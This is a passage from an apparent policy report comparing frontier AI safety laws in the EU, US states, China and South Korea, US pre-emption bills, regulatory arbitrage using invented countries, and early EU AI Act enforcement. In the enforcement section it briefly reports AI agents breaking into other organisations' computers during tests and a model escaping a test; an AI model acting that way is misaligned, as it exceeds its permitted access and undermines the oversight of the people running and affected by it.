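| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | August 2023 | January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California | Generative AI services open to the public | Models of at least 10^26 that meet further criteria |
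| Testing | Required; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer's own assessment | As California | As California, plus a yearly compliance audit | Required before launch, mostly on content | Risk assessment throughout the model's life |
| Published safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary if needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No; results go to the science ministry |
| Weight security | Required, with a target in the code | Developer describes its own measures | As California | As California | General cybersecurity law | No specific rule |
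| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, to the state | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, to the state | As California | Usually within hours, under general cybersecurity rules | No fixed deadline |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Protected | Not in the Act | Protected | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule |
| Power to stop a release | Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | None | None | None | Registration before launch; regulators can suspend a service | Ministry can order a violation to stop |
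| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Civil fines, with a separate limit for repeats | Fines and suspension | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

Two of these laws have not yet taken full effect. The most demanding duties in Illinois's law do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). South Korea's law is in force, but the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

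### Where the laws have converged

All five frontier laws expect developers to assess powerful models for serious dangers and to have a system for dealing with those dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments, including the EU code and the three state laws, and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary.

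Outside the United States, publication is the weakest of the four. Signatories of the European code send their full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps assess or reduce the risks. South Korean law requires companies to send the results to a ministry. The American states rely on publication because they have given their officials few other powers. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes a company disclose its risks and leaves buyers to judge them.

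California also makes companies disclose because developers know most about their own models. SB 53 lets them design the safeguards but requires them to reveal some of the evidence, which officials can then check. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that this should give legislators better information for later laws.

The European Court of Human Rights could reason as it did in *Sheffield and Horsham* and find no consensus among these laws because their details differ too much. Or it could follow *Goodwin*, treat differences of detail as unsurprising, and give weight to the trend from no such laws to five in under three years. *Goodwin* is the later case, and its reasoning fits better here. Under that reasoning, a government that did not require its frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks at all would have to justify that choice.

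CSIS traces the agreement to the same experts, companies and campaign groups working on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, supported California's first attempt at a frontier law and then chaired one of the working groups for the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated intentionally.

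The agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are right, because one group's mistake could appear in all of them. That matters less when judging whether a consensus exists, since the European Court of Human Rights gives weight to Council of Europe treaties even though governments negotiate them together.

A more serious weakness is that the laws converged on what the leading developers were already doing. California's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state bills that CSIS examined included that duty. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A legal minimum set at existing practice would still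 bind the less careful companies and prevent the others from quietly dropping their commitments, but it wouldn't make the most careful ones any safer.

### The same words with different strength

The European code and California's SB 53 differ on when a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights. Under the European code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes stolen weights. SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer may have nothing to report in California until someone is hurt. By then, officials have lost their best chance to warn the likely targets.

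The rules also differ widely on smaller harms. If a model's advice leads to one person's death, the European code can require a report within ten days. The state laws concentrate on certain failures of control and on catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. California's 24-hour deadline is shorter than Europe's ten days, but it applies to far fewer events.

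Rules on securing model weights differ in a similar way. The European code expects developers to protect weights against outside hackers and disloyal employees, and it lists the kinds of measures needed. The states require a developer to describe its own security practices and follow them, so a developer that commits to little can easily comply.

The Illinois audit has the same limit, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework calls for a ten-day weapons test and the company ran one, the company passes, even if ten days is too short. Still, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond California and New York, where developers need only disclose whether they used outside assessors.

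Under the European code, signatories must have independent evaluators assess the model itself, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they give developers some room to avoid the check. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

Penalties vary more than anything else in the table. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about $600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California, and roughly $20,000 in South Korea. Small fines are unlikely to change whether a company delays a release when a rival is about to launch, though they can still work if companies fear bad publicity or customers insist on compliance.

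California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and the EU does so through a general directive that covers breaches of the AI Act. New York removed whistleblower protection from its law, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity. Such protection places little burden on companies, and an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company isn't following its published framework.

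### Where the laws diverge

Most of the models that Europe counts as frontier models are exempt in the American states. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS found three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen between that and the European threshold. The true figures are probably higher, because developers often keep the training compute of their newest models secret. The states' revenue test narrows coverage further, because a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and be exempt from most of the duties in all three states.

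The laws also cover different dangers. All three state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed without meaningful human control, and loss of control over the model. The European code adds large-scale manipulation, and the EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights and environmental damage. What counts as manipulation depends partly on local politics, as morals did in *Handyside*.

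In China, a provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could shape public opinion. The national standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and others concern discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. In a voluntary safety framework, Chinese officials have warned about biological weapons and loss of control, but the registration rules, unlike European rules, do not require anyone to evaluate a model for those dangers. They also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers internal deployment and models sold only abroad, the two cases that foreigners have the most reason to care about.

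The governments' powers to stop a release have very little in common. China can prevent a release. The Commission generally acts afterward, by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law. The three American states can fine a developer that breaks its promises but cannot keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer has disclosed everything it should.

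The European Court of Human Rights could not claim that states already agreed on the remedy, so only the severity of the harm could justify giving them less discretion over frontier AI rules.

### Whose agreement counts

A simple count also leaves out where the models are developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. All three are based in California, and New York and Illinois have no comparable developer. France has Mistral, the EU's best-known contender, and South Korea has several ambitious companies, but neither country has a developer among the most advanced. China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others.

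A government without frontier developers gives up little by regulating them. If one country built all the frontier models and every other country required thirty days of weapons testing, the near-unanimous agreement would show what importing countries want but little about what host governments could accept. Importing countries' preferences are useful to know because their people bear much of the risk, but agreement among them should be counted separately from agreement among host countries.

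California matters more than its single entry suggests, because it accepted duties that fall on its own most valuable companies. China, the other large host of frontier companies, regulates AI services offered to the public more strictly but has no comparable duty on catastrophic risk. The US government has no binding frontier law, though its June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing before release. South Korea passed Asia's first comprehensive binding AI law, according to the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, and most other governments there have kept to voluntary approaches.

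The governments that host the leading developers do not yet agree on catastrophic risk. US participation in a consensus depends on Congress, which has spent two years arguing about whether to let states regulate in the meantime.

### Floor or ceiling in the United States

The US Constitution lets Congress displace state law with federal law, partly or completely, which Americans call pre-emption. The federal minimum wage is a uniform floor, and many states have set higher ones. For medical devices, federal law generally bars states from adding safety requirements, which Americans call a ceiling. EU lawyers call a ceiling full harmonisation if the rule is also compulsory.

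The first major attempt to stop state AI laws, a 2025 proposal, would have suspended them for ten years without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A second attempt also failed. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to pre-empt them. The framework aims for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as quoted in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

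By June, the debate had moved from whether to regulate frontier models to who should do it. OpenAI proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It included many of the state laws' duties but would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

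In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors wrote that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason for a federal minimum standard, because people in Ohio suffer if California's rule is too weak. It does not explain why Illinois should be forbidden to go further, since a stricter audit there, like a longer test in Alder, endangers nobody elsewhere.

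The case for a ceiling has to rest on developers' costs and legislators' fear of fifty different sets of rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced by American states and 150 enacted. But only three of the enacted laws impose comprehensive safety duties on frontier developers, and they share most of their definitions, so the patchwork on frontier safety is small. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that these three laws could become a national standard in practice without any federal law.

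Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft takes the states' current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption so sweeping that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

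### The narrower July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would pre-empt state requirements for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, decide what their own agencies buy and regulate how people use AI.

Those three areas cover nearly everything that California, New York and Illinois have required of frontier developers, but the list omits stronger measures that no state has yet adopted. As worded, the bill would stop Illinois from making a developer publish its security practices but might let the state order the developer to improve them. The bill also bars only "new" obligations, without defining the word. Courts would have to decide whether it spares SB 53, which already exists, or covers any duty that the federal law does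 not itself impose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to build. It also objected that the three-year limit on pre-emption had been removed, leaving no end date. The bill's text supports the concern about timing, since developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit.

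In several other ways the bill is stronger than the state laws.

- It would make stolen weights a reportable incident even if nobody had been hurt.
- It would cover a developer with only $50 million in revenue over three years, provided that the company had spent $1 billion on AI in that time. This would reach many of the laboratories that the states' revenue test misses.
- The very largest developers would face licensed assessors who judge whether their safeguards are adequate, a harder question than whether the company kept its promises.
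- The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the civil penalty for defying an order at up to $10 million a day for each violation.

No American state has anything like that last power. A ceiling on state rules is much easier to defend when the federal rule is strict, so the bill is a better bargain than the 2025 moratorium was. But officials could only raise its compute threshold, not lower it, even though better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable. If dangerous models came to fall below the threshold, states might be unable to apply the pre-empted duties to them. A fixed end date, like the one in the June draft, would at least have forced Congress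 to revisit the issue.

### After the November elections

Neither chamber of Congress has passed a frontier AI bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

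The Senate is less far along. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill but had not published any text. The bill would give developers a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block certain unsafe models. Stan reports that the senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

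Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will survive the change, though a federal standard could follow. The president can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts that the threat of a veto will push Congress toward a lighter law.

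It might equally produce a trade, since the White House wants pre-emption and many Democrats want binding duties. When the June draft appeared, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, proposed a test for such a deal, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A federal minimum would pass that test because states could add to it. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would have to match the strongest state law when Congress passed it, and then be updated as the models changed.

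## Regulatory arbitrage: whether developers move, and how far market access rules follow them

Governments considering strict AI rules often hear that developers will leave. This would be a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply to it. Whether it works depends on what triggers the rule. A developer can escape a rule on training by training its models in another country. But a market access rule applies to anyone who sells or offers a product in a territory, wherever it was made, so a developer can lawfully avoid the rule only by staying out of that market.

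### What a developer compares

Suppose a developer has its offices and servers in Alder, with its thirty-day weapons test, and sells its model worldwide. Birch still requires only ten days. If the developer cares only about money, six yearly amounts settle what it will do:

- R is the profit it makes from customers in Alder, before any cost of complying.
- C is the cost of meeting Alder's rule for the model it sells there.
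- E is the extra cost of applying the same safeguards everywhere else, for example because releases come later.
- D is the extra cost of keeping a separate version or release date for Alder.
- M is the cost of moving to Birch, spread over several years.
- P is the expected penalty for breaking the rule: the chance that Alder catches the developer, multiplied by the fine and the sales it would then lose.

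Under a market access rule, a developer does best by choosing the cheapest of four options. Complying everywhere costs C + E, complying only in Alder costs C + D, withholding the model from Alder costs R (the value of its customers there), and breaking the rule costs P. Complying everywhere is cheaper than complying only in Alder if E is smaller than D.

Under a market access rule, relocating to Birch costs the developer M and removes none of these costs. The developer must still either comply to serve Alder's customers or give them up and lose R.

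A developer can, by contrast, avoid a rule on training in Alder by moving its training to Birch. The move costs M, and the developer can still sell in Alder. It will move if M is smaller than both the cost of complying and P. It can avoid a rule on internal deployment in the same way, since its staff can use a model that runs on servers in Birch.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. The developer earns $3 billion a year worldwide and makes a profit of $600 million from Alder (R). Meeting Alder's rule costs $220 million (C), applying it everywhere else adds $30 million (E), and a separate version for Alder would add $90 million (D). Moving costs $200 million a year (M). Alder can fine the developer 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $90 million, and shut it out of the market. If a developer that breaks the rule has an even chance of both, P is half of the combined $690 million in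 fines and lost profit, or $345 million.

| Choice | Cost if the rule covers sales in Alder ($ million) | Cost if the rule covers training in Alder ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 250 | 250 |
| Comply only where required | 310 | Requires moving some training |
| Withhold the model from Alder | 600 | 850 |
| Relocate to Birch and keep selling in Alder | 450 | 200 |
| Break the rule | 345 | 345 |

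The developer follows the market access rule worldwide, which also protects people in Birch. It avoids the training rule by moving, but keeps selling in Alder.

Small changes in the figures would change the developer's choice. If a separate version for Alder cost $10 million, the developer would comply only there, and Birch would gain nothing. If Alder were a small market worth $50 million, the developer would withhold the model. If Alder could impose the fine but not shut the developer out, P would fall to $45 million and breaking the rule would be by far the cheapest choice.

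M is the hardest amount to estimate, because a developer can move only part of its operations. To move its headquarters, it would have to persuade hundreds of researchers to emigrate, but it may be able to move a training run just by renting servers abroad, if someone there has enough chips and electricity. A rule that depends on where the servers are is therefore much easier to escape than one that depends on where the company is based.

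### Factories, carbon and bank loans

Economists have studied the same choice in industries with longer records. The best-known worry is the pollution haven, a country whose lax environmental rules attract dirty factories. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act regulated some much more tightly than others, depending on their industry and local air quality, so she could compare the two groups. The heavily regulated firms increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but they did not particularly favour poor countries.

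*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, those costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade. So pollution-control costs did shift some production abroad, but other factors mattered far more to where companies made their goods.

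The climate equivalent is carbon leakage, in which a country cuts its emissions and some of them reappear abroad. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) examined the emissions of 1,122 multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014. The EU's carbon market covered 261 of these companies, and the researchers found no sign that those 261 had shifted emissions out of Europe. But the carbon price was low in most of those years, and the result may not hold for a high price.

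Forecasts from economic models are more pessimistic. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage?* On average, increases elsewhere would offset 14% of the emissions cuts made by a group of countries, or 6% if those countries also charged importers for the carbon in their goods. Such a charge is a kind of market access rule because it depends on where a company sells, not where it produces.

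Banks can move money abroad more easily than steelmakers can move plants. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to places with lighter regulation, using data on flows from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. But the pattern was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, and lax rules alone did not attract much money. A lax country that hoped to attract AI training would likewise need power, chips and courts that developers trust to protect their model weights.

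Business can also shift to foreign-regulated firms without any company moving. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied Britain, where the regulator had set a separate capital requirement for each bank. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement, that bank lent less. British branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' capital rules, offset about a third of the reduction by lending more. Britain had left those branches to foreign regulators, much as Alder would have to admit Birch's models under mutual recognition.

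### When a strict market raises standards elsewhere

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). California had dirty air and a huge car market, and Congress let it set stricter exhaust standards than the rest of the country. The standards applied to cars sold in California, so carmakers could not avoid them by building cars in Ohio. Once companies were making cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose the same standards elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's.

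The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a jurisdiction can set standards for the world if it has a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also target something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for the strict market. In the worked example, that last condition holds when D is larger than E.

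*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced websites it did not bind. The study tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Websites substantially cut their connections to outside technology companies, whether or not the law applied to them. Competition suffered, because Google lost less than its smaller rivals and gained market share.

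Pollution havens and the California effect are compatible because they mostly involve different kinds of rule. Companies have moved to escape rules that apply where they operate, such as smokestack limits and bank capital requirements, but have changed their products to meet rules that apply where they sell, such as exhaust standards.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread, both through companies' products and through other countries' laws. They thought spread through products was most likely for large American companies selling high-risk systems. Their forecast applies less to frontier developers because they wrote it before ChatGPT and before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models.

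Frontier safety duties probably differ in how easily a company can confine them to one market. Safety training changes the model itself, and maintaining a version without it for other countries would be expensive and hard to defend in public. A published risk summary is available to everyone at once. A waiting period before release is easy to confine to one country, since the developer can launch elsewhere first. Strict market rules are therefore more likely to spread safeguards built into a model to other countries than to spread release delays. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sketches a scenario in which the EU's market gradually pulls even developers of open models towards safer release practices, though no evidence yet supports it.

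### What AI developers have done so far

The best evidence on AI concerns late or missing releases. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared the release of 375 language models in Europe and the United States between June 2018 and May 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that 11% of the models came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% in Britain. The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

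That is weak reassurance about the Act, because the study ended more than two months before the Commission could fine anyone under it. But it does show that developers had usually found the European market worth the effort. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also reports that no publicly released model was delayed in or withheld from the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. Possible reasons are that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and that the companies had matured, with compliance departments and more to gain from selling widely.

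Euronews notes that developers blame the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest technology platforms. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a version of its Llama model that handles images in the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' data. Companies have reason to blame laws they want to change, so the study's findings are better evidence than the companies' explanations.

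Developers have found it easier to threaten to leave a jurisdiction than to leave. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The threat may still have been useful, because a government that believes a developer will leave may weaken the rule before the developer acts.

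There is very little evidence that safety rules have made developers relocate. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by United Nations University head Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers may move to less restrictive countries if safety audits become too burdensome, but it names no developer that has done so. Most binding frontier rules are also less than two years old.

Developers move training abroad when a rule threatens something they cannot do without. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in south-east Asia, where they could use the Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Those controls protect national security and are far more burdensome than a thirty-day test, but the case shows that a large developer can train models abroad while its staff stay at home.

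Frontier training mostly takes place in the United States. By Epoch AI's count in May 2025, the country had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. This concentration predates nearly all the safety laws, so developers cannot have gathered there to escape them. Within the United States, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in California after SB 53 took effect, although they could have moved to a neighboring state such as Nevada. But complying with SB 53 costs them little, so legislators cannot infer from this how they would react to a demanding rule.

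GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull both its widely available Fable model and its restricted Mythos model. It suggests that such controls may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Under the decision model, Alder could stop arbitrage by regulating sales instead of training. But every other country could do the same, and if forty countries each required their own weapons test at $20 million a year, the tests would cost a developer $800 million a year, more than the developer in the example earns from Alder. Large companies could pay, while smaller ones would stay out of many markets.

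*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and regulatory fragmentation. Governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to promote national interests, and companies try to influence those rules. If governments make it easy to operate across borders under one country's rules, companies can choose the country with the laxest rules, but the market breaks up if each government insists on its own. Lancieri expects clubs of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules among themselves, but thinks high stakes and conflicting interests will keep pulling governments towards isolation.

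The trade-off between national variation and shared rules depends on the obligation. If forty countries each required a different label for AI-generated images, developers would find it a nuisance but would have no reason to relocate. If each country required its own weapons tests, the tests would mostly repeat one another, so a shared minimum would save developers money and leave them less to gain from choosing a lax country. Countries would lose little by agreeing to that minimum, unless they wanted to attract developers with weak tests.

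Marwala similarly proposes that governments recognise each other's core safety standards and make market access depend on a "governance passport", an auditable record of how a developer trained and tested its model. Recognition reduces duplicate testing, but Alder would be relying on whoever had checked the record. If Birch approved passports without checking them, regulatory arbitrage would return.

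### Whether strict rules drive development abroad

Politicians usually claim that strict regulation does broader harm than prompting a company to move its servers. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". On this view, talent and investment gradually collect in the country with the loosest rules, and strict countries end up depending on models they did not help make.

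*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) disputes both the cost of regulation and the benefit of abandoning it. It argues that well-designed rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. It also argues that any lead gained through deregulation would be brief, since the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gave up safety rules for speed would therefore still face the risk after losing its lead.

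The evidence supports part of this reply. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review the article cites, concludes that the effects on trade, jobs and factory locations are generally small. But it also finds that the benefits of the innovation induced by regulation do not appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. These findings support the claim that regulation is affordable, but not that it pays for itself. Tesla and BYD also had generous public support, so they are poor evidence for the effect of standards alone.

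The shrinking gap can also support the other side. If a rival is only months behind, a rule that delays a developer by months could lose it the lead, and a government that believes the leader will gain a decisive advantage will care about that delay. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a short lead is worth. A thirty-day test would matter much to competitiveness only if the race were unusually close.

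Europe is the usual warning example because it has strict rules and few frontier developers. Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that the gap is better explained by Europe's fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting skilled immigrants. The timing supports her on AI safety rules, since American developers were well ahead before the AI Act existed. Older European laws, such as the GDPR, could still have contributed.

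### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU wrote the AI Act mainly as a market access rule. Under Article 2, it applies to all providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. For AI systems, it also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open and poses no systemic risk.

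A market access rule can also regulate training. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to training anywhere in the world, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under laxer law. A developer that moves its training to Birch must still have this policy to sell in the EU.

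The Act gives regulators much less power over a model that a company keeps out of the EU. When Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies in 2026, European authorities learned very little about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. Britain had no frontier AI law and got access by cooperating with the company. OpenAI then offered the Commission access to a model that could find security flaws, according to LaCasse's May report, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Both examples predate the EU's enforcement powers, but a developer's goodwill will still matter wherever the law does not apply.

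### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its four main powers are to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to change its practices and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

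The Commission began by asking for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies, but said that some leading developers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact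 with them.

Pressure grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a test.

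In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to become able to check developers' reports about themselves, because the most demanding duties rely on those reports.

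### Staff and politics

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). That may be enough people to read answers to a questionnaire, but evaluating each new model from every leading developer would be much harder, since some release several a year. The office also has a whistleblower channel, which may be its easiest way to learn what companies leave out of their answers.

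The EU faces political pressure both to tighten and to loosen its regulation of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and that the Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating more strictly when other countries might not follow. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was too weak. The US government opposes international AI rules, and large European fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump.

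European lawmakers have made some concessions, postponing the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The duties on frontier models stayed in force. Competition between countries can therefore weaken a rule even if no developer moves, because governments may act on the fear that one will.

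Removing a leading model from the market is the EU's strongest sanction, but also the one it would find hardest to use. European companies and public services depend heavily on American software, so removal would hurt them as well as the developer. Developers know this. In the worked example, suppose that a developer that breaks the rule still has an even chance of paying the $90 million fine. For complying to be cheaper, Alder would have to convince the developer that its chance of losing the market was more than about one in three.

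## How models and their capabilities spread from one country to another

The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from its market, but people may already have copies, or a developer elsewhere may have built an equivalent. Model diffusion is the spread of a model, or of equivalent capability, to users and developers in other countries, and it can happen without any company relocating. A model can reach people abroad as an online service or as a file. A rival can also train its own model on the original's answers, steal the original's weights, or develop the same capability independently.

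### Online access

Most foreign users reach a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, through an app or a programming interface. Questions and answers cross the border in seconds, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. This form of access gives regulators the most options, because the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Alder, the invented country with the thirty-day weapons test, can require any of these measures as a condition of serving its people.

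Developers find it hard to keep out users from particular countries. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that open fraudulent accounts in bulk and resell the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

### Published weights

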